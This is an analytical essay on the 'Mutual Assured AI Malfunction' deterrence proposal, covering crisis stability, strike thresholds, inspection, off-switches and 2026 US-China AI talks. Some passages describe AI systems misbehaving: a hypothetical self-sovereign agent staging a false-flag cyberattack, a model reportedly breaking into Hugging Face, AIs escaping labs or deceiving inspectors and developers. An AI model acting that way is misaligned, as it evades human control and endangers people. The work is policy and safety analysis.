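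Ivanov could run his tests because anyone can download the models he used. An American agency could run the same tests on any Chinese model whose developer had released the base version, but Chinese analysts cannot do this with the closed models of the leading American companies. Neither side can test the other's unreleased models. To verify a limit on perplexity, each government would have to let the other test its best unreleased model, which is the one it would least want anyone to copy.

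## Would the standoff hold in a crisis or invite a first strike?

A standoff that holds in ordinary times may still break down in a crisis. Strategists call a standoff crisis-stable if neither side would gain by attacking first, even when each fears that the other is about to attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear war, illustrated an unstable standoff in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar in the dark. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and because he knows that the other suspects the same of him.

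Under MAD, striking first does not help, because the victim's submarines can still destroy the attacker. States have more reason to strike first under MAIM, because early sabotage may gain them time on a rival that may later become too strong to sabotage.

### Why a government might not wait

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised this danger in their RAND commentary in March 2025, the month the paper came out. In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they expect the two governments to watch each other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived. They warn that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

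Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then block an attack. This would matter even if spies could see everything. In most crises a government can delay its decision while it looks for better information, but here the chance to act would disappear at some point, and no government would know in advance when.

Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes how the standoff could become a "preemptive spiral". Each government reasons that it will be attacked and lose if its rival believes it is close to superintelligence, so it should attack first. Each also knows that the other is reasoning this way, which adds to the pressure to attack first.

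The argument for a spiral has a gap, because destroying a rival's data centers does not protect one's own. The rival would still have its hackers and missiles, and would now have a reason to use them. To be safe, the first attacker would have to disable those too, which is very hard against a nuclear power.

A government that fears an attack could also try to protect itself by reaching superintelligence before the attack came, skipping safety tests and putting all its chips into one project. Its rival would see the kind of dash that MAIM is supposed to punish, and would have reason to attack sooner. Fear of an attack can therefore bring one forward even if striking first gives no direct protection.

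Operators tighten security when tension rises, so hackers may lose their access if they wait. An agency that had spent years preparing secret access to a rival's network might therefore advise its leaders to use it early in a crisis.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the collection's five papers. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long, murky period before AGI, in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize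 its nuclear deterrent.

MAIM is meant to hold off superintelligence for some years, which would lengthen the period that worries Kreps. Each of those years would carry some risk of an attack. But the extra time would also reduce the accident risk that worries Brundage, and neither argument shows which risk is larger.

The two sides could in principle make a deal, but Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, explains why they might not in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), drawing on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys so much that two rational states should both prefer some bargain to fighting. Fearon argued that they fight anyway mainly because each conceals its strength and resolve, and because neither can be sure that the other will keep a bargain. Delaney thinks both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before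 superintelligence, since nothing could bind a country that had become dominant.

### An illustrative strike threshold

A simple example with invented numbers shows how fear can feed on itself. Suppose an attack on a rival's AI project costs the attacker 30, counting retaliation and the risk of a wider war, while domination by the rival costs 100. The attack is certain to work, and this is the last chance to make it. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is attempting a breakout, meaning a dash that will end in its sole possession of superintelligence. Waiting then costs 100*q* on average, so the government does better to attack if

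100*q* > 30, or *q* > 30%.

At 31% it attacks, although it thinks the rival is probably doing nothing of the kind.

If the attack works only with probability *s*, it prevents an average loss of 100*qs*, and the threshold rises to 30/(100*s*).

| What the government expects | It attacks if a breakout seems more likely than |
|---|---|
| The attack costs 30 and is certain to work | 30% |
| The attack costs 30 and works half the time | 60% |
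| Retaliation raises the cost of a certain success to 60 | 60% |
| Its own nuclear weapons would limit the cost of domination to 40 | 75% |
| Quiet sabotage costs 5 and works one time in five | 25% |

Doubts about whether sabotage works and fear of retaliation both weaken MAIM as a deterrent, but they also make an attack less tempting in a crisis. Better cyberweapons would do more to deter a state from racing to build superintelligence, but they would also make a nervous government quicker to attack. Governments that followed the paper's advice to invest in cyberattacks would accept some added risk of a first strike.

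Quiet sabotage usually fails, but it has the lowest threshold in the table because it takes so few resources to attempt. Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND commentators, makes a similar point in the Kreps and colleagues collection. He argues that making an attack likely to fail discourages it only if the attempt takes substantial resources, and some attacks on AI projects would take very few.

So far the government has considered only what its rival wants. It also has to consider what its rival fears. Suppose each side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is already attempting a breakout. Suppose also that a government which expects an attack will start a breakout to protect itself. If *x* is the chance that a rival with no such plans expects an attack, then

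*q* = 20% + 80% × *x*.

*q* passes 30% when *x* passes 12.5%. If both governments put *x* at 10%, then *q* is 28% and both wait. Then one holds a military exercise, the other puts its forces on alert, and each raises its estimate of *x* to 15%. *q* is now 32%, so both have reason to attack, although neither has begun a breakout or thinks the other probably has. Each can work out that the other has passed its threshold, so each should expect an attack, which pushes *x* toward 100%.

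Less suspicion at the start leaves more room for error. If each side began with a 5% fear of a breakout, *x* would have to pass about 26% before either attacked. False alarms would quickly use up that room. In the earlier example of monthly intelligence assessments, one alarm left the chance of a recursion at about 16%, but a second in a row would raise it to about 62%.

A government may raise its rival's fears while trying to calm them. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organize, with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat.

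The example depends heavily on speed, because a breakout protects a frightened state only if it can finish before the attack arrives. If superintelligence takes two years from the start of a recursion, a sensible government would not start one to defend against an attack expected next week. The upper end of Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years therefore supports their argument here. If the process took a few weeks, the spiral would be a serious danger.

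### Past cases and future leaders

Hendrycks and colleagues recall two occasions during the Cold War when people considered attacking a rival before it could build nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war, and fight one if necessary, to make it accept international control of atomic energy. No Western government took his advice, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

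Washington came closer to acting against China between 1960 and 1964. Using declassified records, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found that officials considered covert sabotage, air strikes and commando raids from Taiwan. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but he was not interested. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

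The Chinese case is mildly reassuring. The United States did not attack, even though it was far stronger and China had no way to retaliate against American cities. But American officials had decided they could tolerate a nuclear-armed China. In the example's terms, they put the harm from waiting well below 100. A government that expected superintelligence to end its independence would reason more like Russell than like the State Department.

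In both cases the possible attacker already had the weapon and wanted to stop someone else from getting it. MAIM mostly concerns the reverse, in which a country that has fallen behind attacks the leader. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low, but they found preventive war more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop one. A leader that had just built AGI might therefore attack its rivals' data centers before they caught up. MAIM would make this easier, because every state would have left its projects exposed.

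A weaker state might still prefer a fight. Mueller observes that a country losing the AI race could welcome an exchange of attacks that damaged both sides' projects but cost its rival more. This undermines threats to retaliate in kind, because China would lose less than the United States if both lost their largest data centers. Mueller also cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because they thought their position would otherwise keep getting worse. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might think the same way.

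But he also gives reasons why they might not. They could follow close behind, let the Americans make the breakthroughs, spy on them, and count on putting the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, an attack would gain them little.

Fearon, who also wrote for the collection, thinks a deliberate attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear forces is unlikely even with help from AGI. The operation would be enormously complex, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. He worries more about each side's fear of the other during an intense crisis or in the first days of a war. He also thinks AGI would not free any great power from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so falling behind would be less catastrophic than MAIM's proponents suppose. If leaders agreed with him, the table row with the 75% threshold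 would apply.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could thus matter more than what it can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) examines this through six RAND exercises using a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

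Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China in a crisis. They also favored responses aggressive enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those most worried about AI's safety leaned toward an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead. Participants often wanted a way to find out quickly whether the advantage was real. The six discussions involved people playing American officials, so they cannot show how a Chinese government would react. But they suggest that believing in a lasting advantage, the belief most likely to make a government attack, would also weaken the checks that might prevent an attack.

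MAIM's proponents are counting on more leaders to take superintelligence seriously for deterrence to work, but those leaders would also have the most reason to strike early. The newsletter Import AI drew a similar dilemma from the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's paper: policymakers who understand how much powerful AI could change the world may be more inclined to attack a rival's project, yet keeping them ignorant seems crazy.

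### Attacks by someone else

The strike-threshold example assumes that each side knows who attacked it, which covert sabotage makes doubtful. Mueller notes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a cyberattack or sabotage might leave few clues. A third party could exploit that uncertainty.

*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) revives an old worry of nuclear strategists. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting, or worsens an existing crisis between them, because it expects to benefit. Writers on the subject have usually imagined this third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally of one of the powers, or a terrorist group. An ally, for example, might start a crisis to draw in its protector.

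Panda adds to that list a "self-sovereign" AI agent, one that earns enough money to pay for its own computing and so does not depend on any one company's data center. It could hire people, break into military networks, or pose as a trusted analyst online and publish false evidence that one country had moved its warheads. It would not need access to nuclear weapons or any intent to start a war.

One of his scenarios is close to MAIM. Two nuclear powers compete to regulate advanced AI and the chips it runs on, and their measures threaten the machines the agent uses. The agent launches a cyberattack on one power and makes the other look responsible. Even if investigators found the agent, a frightened government might believe that its adversary was controlling it.

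Panda offers this as a theoretical possibility and accepts that how plausible it is depends on assumptions about how well people align AI agents with human interests. The risk from human third parties doesn't depend on those assumptions. A state with little AI of its own could sabotage an American project and expect the United States to blame China. MAIM would make this deception easier, because two great powers that had threatened to sabotage each other would each be the obvious suspect in any unexplained failure of the other's project.

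Victims of a cyberattack do not always know who attacked them. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* recounts a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff found the intrusion but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had done it. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that people would have called it cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. A foreign laboratory whose AI escaped during a crisis might be much slower to admit it, and its rival might not believe the admission.

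Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* simulated a meeting of senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need, since the answer would also shape other countries' responses.

Fearon writes that a military which suspects intruders in its networks cannot tell whether a malfunction is an enemy's work or its own fault. He thinks this slightly favors peace, because commanders who distrust their own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation. AI developers would have the same doubt about a failed training run, but the effect would be less peaceful, because in a crisis they might mistake an ordinary bug for sabotage.

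Most mistaken accusations would follow a modest loss, since an attack that is easy to hide usually does limited damage. Mueller also sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders have to choose them at some point. A mistaken accusation would therefore be most dangerous when leaders were already close to attacking.

### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

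Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about poor visibility by arguing that any race to superintelligence is dangerous with or without MAIM. The same answer applies to first strikes, and two works that do not set out to defend MAIM support it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it is not in any country's interest to race its rivals to AGI. They include preventive war among five catastrophic risks they associate with AI, and think it especially plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A rival that believes AGI would bring dominance could start such a war even without a doctrine of sabotage.

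They set out the choice as a game between two countries. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out the risks that even the winner would run and the benefits of cooperation. Once they include these, the payoffs look like this:

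| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are meant to show only the order of the payoffs. Each country now does best by doing what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. With these payoffs, it should hold back if *p* exceeds one third. A country that wants to hold back may still race because it doubts its rival will hold back, much as both governments in the strike example could attack without wanting a war.

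Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend pursuing cooperation with determination but do not yet know whether deterrence is advisable. Deterrence could allow more time for safety research, and cooperation would make that time more useful, so the two might support each other. But deterrence could also create enough hostility to ruin cooperation, and the two researchers call it temporary and potentially unstable.

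Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result using related models for RAND. In his simplest game, the US and Chinese economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

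Root's simplest game supports the forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will be drawn to sabotage. It gives less support to the hope that this will settle into calm deterrence, because the states in his model carry out sabotage instead of just threatening it.

The reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the motive for a first strike, because governments that feared domination would have that motive without it, and third parties could still provoke them. MAIM's proponents also want rivals to explain in advance how they would respond, to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and to keep data centers away from cities. These measures could correct some of the misreadings that Swaine identified and would limit deaths if an attack came. A frightened government could also try limited measures before using missiles, unless better security has already ruled out the mildest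 ones.

Talking still does not help a government that believes it will lose the power to act next month, and a racing state may even learn from advance warnings how long it has. Under MAIM, states would also have to keep their projects exposed and their means of attack ready, which is not necessary in an ordinary race. Mueller points out that a state cannot both protect its AI as well as possible to deter an attack and leave it vulnerable to reassure its rival. MAIM relies on vulnerability, which makes a first strike more likely to succeed. And if governments came to accept sabotage as normal enforcement, as MAIM's proponents want, an attacker would face less political backlash.

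The strike-threshold example can show both effects. It began with a 20% fear of a breakout and a penalty of 30 for attacking, and both sides were safe as long as *x*, the chance that the rival expected an attack, stayed below 12.5%. Suppose MAIM makes sabotage more acceptable, so that the penalty falls to 20. If MAIM also discourages racing enough to cut the fear of a breakout to 5%, the limit on *x* rises to about 16%, and the standoff is a little safer than before. If that fear falls only to 10%, the limit drops to about 11%, and the standoff is more dangerous than without MAIM.

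## What is meant to keep the standoff stable, and how is it meant to end?

The United States and the Soviet Union had to work to keep nuclear deterrence stable, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM would need similar care. They recommend eight measures, most of which would make a mistaken or excessive attack less likely.

| Measure | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Explain the escalation ladder to rivals in advance | A rival mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war |
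| Keep AI chips from smugglers | Terrorists or reckless regimes, which threats may not deter, acquire dangerous AI |
| Prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects | A government has to choose between bombing a project and tolerating it |
| Build data centers far from cities | A strike kills many civilians |
| Tell destabilizing projects apart from ordinary AI services | A state attacks a data center that only runs chatbots |
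| Let AI systems carry out inspections | States refuse inspection because inspectors might steal secrets |
| Install joint off-switches | Nobody can stop a project without attacking another country |
| Agree not to harden data centers | A rumor of fortification convinces a rival that it must act at once |

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for the escalation ladder to be common knowledge, meaning that each government knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose China corrupts an American training run as a limited warning, and American leaders understand it that way. If Chinese leaders aren't sure the Americans understood, they may expect a furious response and put their forces on alert, which would alarm the Americans.

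A government can describe an escalation ladder more easily than it can prove that it is able to carry out its steps. A nuclear power can test one missile in public and still have the others, but a state that demonstrates a cyberattack shows its rival which flaw to fix.

China's help in stopping chip smuggling may be hard to get. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will guard AI chips for the same reason the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, which was to keep it from terrorists. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that illegally reroutes chips to China. Beijing is unlikely to see controls that keep chips out of China as a joint effort against terrorism.

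Placing data centers in remote areas would save lives if an attack came, but it would also make an attack easier to order, since leaders would expect fewer deaths and less outrage. Remote placement would work best for sites with their own power supply, because the escalation ladder includes attacks on power plants, and attacking a plant that also serves a city would endanger the city.

### The ABM Treaty and Open Skies

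The paper's model for an agreement not to harden is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming warheads. If one superpower could block most of the other's retaliation, it might dare to strike first, and the other would have reason to build more missiles or strike sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to leave almost all their territory undefended and protect only two sites each, later reduced to one.

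Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects need a similar understanding because even a rumor that a rival was burying a large data center could cause alarm, though actually burying one would be very expensive.

The comparison with the ABM Treaty fits badly. Under the treaty, a superpower's vulnerability did it no harm unless someone started a nuclear war, but under MAIM, a state that leaves its data centers exposed could lose one because a rival misread what it was doing. Missile interceptors also had a single purpose, and satellites could see them and their large radars. Thick walls and backup power protect a data center from storms and drones as well as from a superpower, and satellites cannot see improvements to its software security.

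The treaty's end is also discouraging. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defenses against missiles from terrorists and rogue states. A ban on hardening would come under the same pressure, since Superintelligence Strategy recommends that developers guard their models against terrorists.

The paper's model for telling dangerous projects from ordinary ones is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. Aerial cameras were well suited to finding tanks and missile launchers, and they can also find a data center, but like satellite images they would not show what its chips were doing. MAIM would need something closer to nuclear inspections, in which outsiders go inside the plant. China never joined Open Skies, the United States left in 2020, and Russia left the following year.

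### Inspection by AI

Inspections have long raised concerns about spying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit, but a visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

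Daley explains this difficulty using work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. The access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same work and suggest avoiding the problem with an AI inspector, which would run inside the data center, read the project's code and commands, and report only whether the site was creating new destabilizing models. A human inspector would be less safe, because people remember what they see and may pass it on.

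The report itself would reveal very little. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten years of daily reports would carry at most about 3,650 bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits.

But such a short report also gives the rival almost nothing to check. The rival would have to trust that the host had not fed the inspector false records, and the host would have to trust that the inspector had no hidden way to send data home. Both would have to trust the AI's judgment, though Superintelligence Strategy calls current methods of controlling AI only moderately dependable. The developer under inspection might also own the AI best able to fool the inspector.

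Even so, a good inspector could be very valuable. In the earlier example of monthly intelligence assessments, one alarm left only about a 16% chance that a recursion was under way. Suppose an AI inspector then visits, and that it recognizes 95% of recursions and wrongly reports one at 1% of sites that have none. A report of a recursion would raise the chance to about 95%, and a clean report would lower it to about 1%.

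These figures assume that the inspector can go everywhere. If it can reach only half of the places where a recursion might be hidden, a clean report still leaves about a 9% chance that one is hidden. AI inspectors would therefore provide little assurance unless states already knew where the chips were, so this measure depends on the chip tracking that the paper recommends to counter smuggling.

Daley warns that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse. Better AI analysis, for example, would help inspectors catch cheating but also infer secrets from records that once seemed harmless. A host that knew this might hand over fewer records, and politicians at home who opposed the agreement could then point to the gaps.

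### Joint off-switches

A state can spy on a rival's project and sabotage it without anyone's permission. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop shared counterparts to spying and sabotage, namely verification and joint off-switches, respectively.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not explain how a joint off-switch would work, but it could build on a feature the paper proposes to counter chip smuggling. A chip with this feature would stop working unless it obtained a cryptographic signature at regular intervals. For a joint off-switch, the chip might need signatures from both governments.

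If one government could use the switch alone, it could sabotage the other's project without missiles, and there would be no doubt about who did it. It would also have power over chips that run the other country's hospitals, banks and perhaps its armed forces. If both governments had to agree to use the switch, neither could abuse it, but a state that was cheating would refuse to turn off its own project.

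A narrower switch might be more acceptable. The paper describes chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, which limits how large a computer anyone can build from them, and chips that need permission to train models. Governments could control those functions and leave ordinary services alone. However, a recursion also involves running thousands of copies of an existing AI, which looks much more like an ordinary service than training does. Each country would also have to trust locks on chips that the other had designed, and the authors accept that such features cannot be perfectly secure.

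### Measures that undermine each other

Superintelligence Strategy recommends that companies vet their staff, give few people access to model weights, and learn from intelligence agencies how hackers break in. Measures that keep out terrorists would also make it harder for a rival superpower to use blackmailed employees and hidden software flaws, so laboratories would find it hard to block the first while staying open to the second.

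The paper's only metric for deterrence makes this conflict worse. Hendrycks and colleagues propose counting the critical zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's maker, that could severely damage a major AI project. To keep the count high, an intelligence agency must not report the flaws it finds. People in both countries use iPhones, so an American agency that kept an iPhone flaw secret for use against Chinese laboratories would leave American laboratories exposed to the same attack, including by terrorists.

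The number of zero-days a government holds is also a poor measure of deterrence. It does not show how long the damage would last or whether the rival knows about the threat. A single update might fix ten flaws in one program. Two governments with hundreds of zero-days each would be well prepared to wreck each other's projects, but a false alarm could still lead them to do it.

A state that builds these tools may appear to be preparing an attack. Hackers often need to plant hidden access long before they use it, and engineers who find it cannot tell whether the intruder wants to deter a recursion or plans to attack soon. If the state explained the escalation ladder in advance, its rival would have an innocent explanation for the intrusion, but no proof that it was the true one.

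The victim would naturally respond by improving its security, which Hendrycks and Khoja would read as hostile if the victim also refused to negotiate. A state that had only locked out an intruder could therefore look aggressive unless talks continued through the incident.

### Would the leader accept monitoring?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. In their plan, states first use the time to set up verification, which would reduce their reliance on spying. Economic growth and better relations follow, and the great powers then develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

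States would move from the standoff to verification because they want the benefits of more capable AI without being attacked for pursuing them.

Daley examines a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. He limits the case to two countries to study how verification would work, and does not mean it as a blueprint. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing.

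He thinks this bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large lead could bring lasting dominance, the trailing country would welcome monitoring, but the leading country would have little reason to accept it.

MAIM starts from the fear that a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance. That prospect would make rivals willing to sabotage the leader, but it would also make the leader reluctant to accept monitoring. The threat of sabotage is meant to reduce this reluctance, because a leader that expects an attack cannot count on turning its lead into dominance and so gives up less by accepting monitoring. This works only if the threat is already believable, and Abecassis objects that a believable threat needs inspections first.

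### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By November 2026 the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had not announced any verification. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the results an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

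The talks are less close to MAIM's subject than their White House name, the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he dislikes the word AI. The Chinese statement refers only to AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert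 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The incident channel could help with one of MAIM's dangers, which is that an accident could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. If an AI escaped from a laboratory and attacked foreign networks, its owner could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would help less after real sabotage, because a saboteur could use it to lie.

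None of the eight items on Xinhua's list provides for inspections, limits on training or rules about sabotage. As in 1963, the two governments have started with measures that do not require intrusive access. This is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that states will not rush to adopt verification without a strong cause. It also shows that diplomacy can begin without such a cause, since nothing in the published results links the talks to a threat of sabotage.

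At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which is the reasoning Daley would expect from a leader. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said it must develop under human control. Fear of losing control of AI could give both countries a reason to hold back, but only if both shared it.

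Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the two governments need reassurance more than threats. In the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect monitoring might provide that much confidence. But a government that expects to win the race and control what it builds will not accept the payoffs this game assumes.

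### From verification to détente

In the paper's conclusion, AI makes countries richer, their leaders see more to gain from trade, and a period of détente (eased tension between rivals) could follow. For this to happen, AI that stops short of a recursion must produce a great deal of wealth before anyone starts one. The wealth seems likely enough, but whether it would come in time is less certain, because the same growth would pay for more chips and better models, which would make a recursion easier to achieve.

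Détente would also depend on trade between the rivals, but Hendrycks and colleagues advise the United States to make more of its own chips. That is sensible insurance against a war over Taiwan. But if both countries made more of their own goods across their economies, each would lose less by breaking with the other. The September summit included a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion of trade, a small step toward closer economic ties.

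During the Cold War, détente and arms control arrived together. The ABM Treaty was one of détente's main achievements, and neither side had to become rich or friendly before signing it. But détente had collapsed by 1980, less than a decade after the treaty. A plan that needs good relations throughout the development of superintelligence would need them to last longer than détente did, or would have to be finished in less time.

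### A supervised recursion

The last step is a recursion, which the standoff exists to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a recursion at full speed would probably end in a loss of control, and they advise against attempting one for now. They hope that states could eventually carry one out slowly, under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

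Superintelligence Strategy describes several layers of protection for a project that uses AIs to do AI research. Developers would train the AIs to be honest and to defer to people, and would limit their hacking skills. They would cut the data center off from outside networks to keep the AIs from copying themselves elsewhere. They would also use lie detectors to look for signs of deception in the AIs' internal processing. Other AIs would check the code these AIs wrote, and people would review the results. Because the AIs would keep changing, the safeguards would have to improve with them, and AIs would do much of the research on safeguards too.

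Human review is partly meant to slow everything to human speed. It is also the safeguard that developers in a hurry would be most tempted to drop. Superintelligence Strategy suggests tracking the share of computing power that a project spends on improving its safeguards, which inspectors could perhaps verify.

"Superintelligence Strategy" takes its standard for acceptable risk from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three chances in a million. The paper argues that states should stay near that figure, and warns that officials in a race might accept a risk above 10%.

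Nobody could establish by experiment that the chance of failure is below three in a million. If a project passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. Reaching three in a million would take about a million successful tests, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that developers cannot safely run repeated large tests of the later stages of a recursion. Compton's colleagues could use physics to calculate the danger. AI researchers would need a comparable theory, but the paper describes their current methods as largely trial and error.

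"Superintelligence Strategy" does not say which states would take part in supervision, who could halt the work, or who would command the finished superintelligence. It mentions a similar idea earlier, an international consortium sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, but does not pursue it because policymakers have shown less interest in it.

A slow joint project would also be easy for a cheater to overtake. Suppose the joint project advances at twice the old human pace, while a secret recursion advances at ten times that pace and starts two years of work behind. After *t* years the two are level if

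10*t* = 2 + 2*t*, or *t* = 0.25.

The cheater catches up in three months, so inspectors would have to find the secret project, and governments would have to agree to stop it, before then. The participants would therefore need to keep their means of sabotage ready until the joint project was finished, even if relations had been good for years.

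## What does the paper say should happen if deterrence fails?

The standoff could break down long before any joint project begins, and *Superintelligence Strategy* has no chapter on what governments should do if it does. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this only in scattered sentences about the escalation ladder, data center locations and inspections. Their nonproliferation advice also includes safeguards to use if a recursion goes ahead.

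*Superintelligence Strategy* may omit this because its authors expect rivals to sabotage each other by default, which gives them less reason to ask what follows if the sabotage does not work. Hendrycks announced the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. The moderator who featured the post praised its candor but complained that it described things the authors wanted as if they were certain to happen.

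| Failure | What the authors provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A state ignores the threat | Sabotage, beginning with mild and covert attacks | How long to wait before escalating |
| The victim detects the sabotage and retaliates | An escalation ladder that both sides know in advance | Terms for ending the exchange |
| Sabotage only delays the project | Harsher attacks | How long the delay must last, and when to stop |
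| The ladder reaches broader hostilities | Data centers far from cities, inspections that help confine the conflict to AI | Any further step, or a way back down |
| A recursion runs unseen | Espionage and inspections to prevent this | What to do on discovering it late |
| One state gains superintelligence | Nothing specific | How the others should protect themselves or negotiate |
| The developer loses control | Safeguards to install beforehand | How to stop an AI that has escaped |
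| AI becomes too cheap or dispersed to sabotage | Inspections by AI | How to find and stop a hidden project |

### Climbing the ladder

If a state races despite the threat of sabotage, its rivals are supposed to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to turn from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks "when subtlety proves too constraining", and perhaps to missiles "should these measures falter". Each failed attack is thus answered with a more severe one. Superintelligence Strategy does not explain how a government would know that an attack had failed. A covert attack may take months to show results, and by then the recursion may have finished.

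Hendrycks and Khoja add that once a racing state has shown its hostility by hardening its project and refusing to negotiate, its rivals "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not specify these steps. Since the racing state would already have endured milder attacks, they presumably mean strikes on data centers or threats against things other than AI. Hardening would give the rivals a better justification for attacking, but it would also make the project harder to attack.

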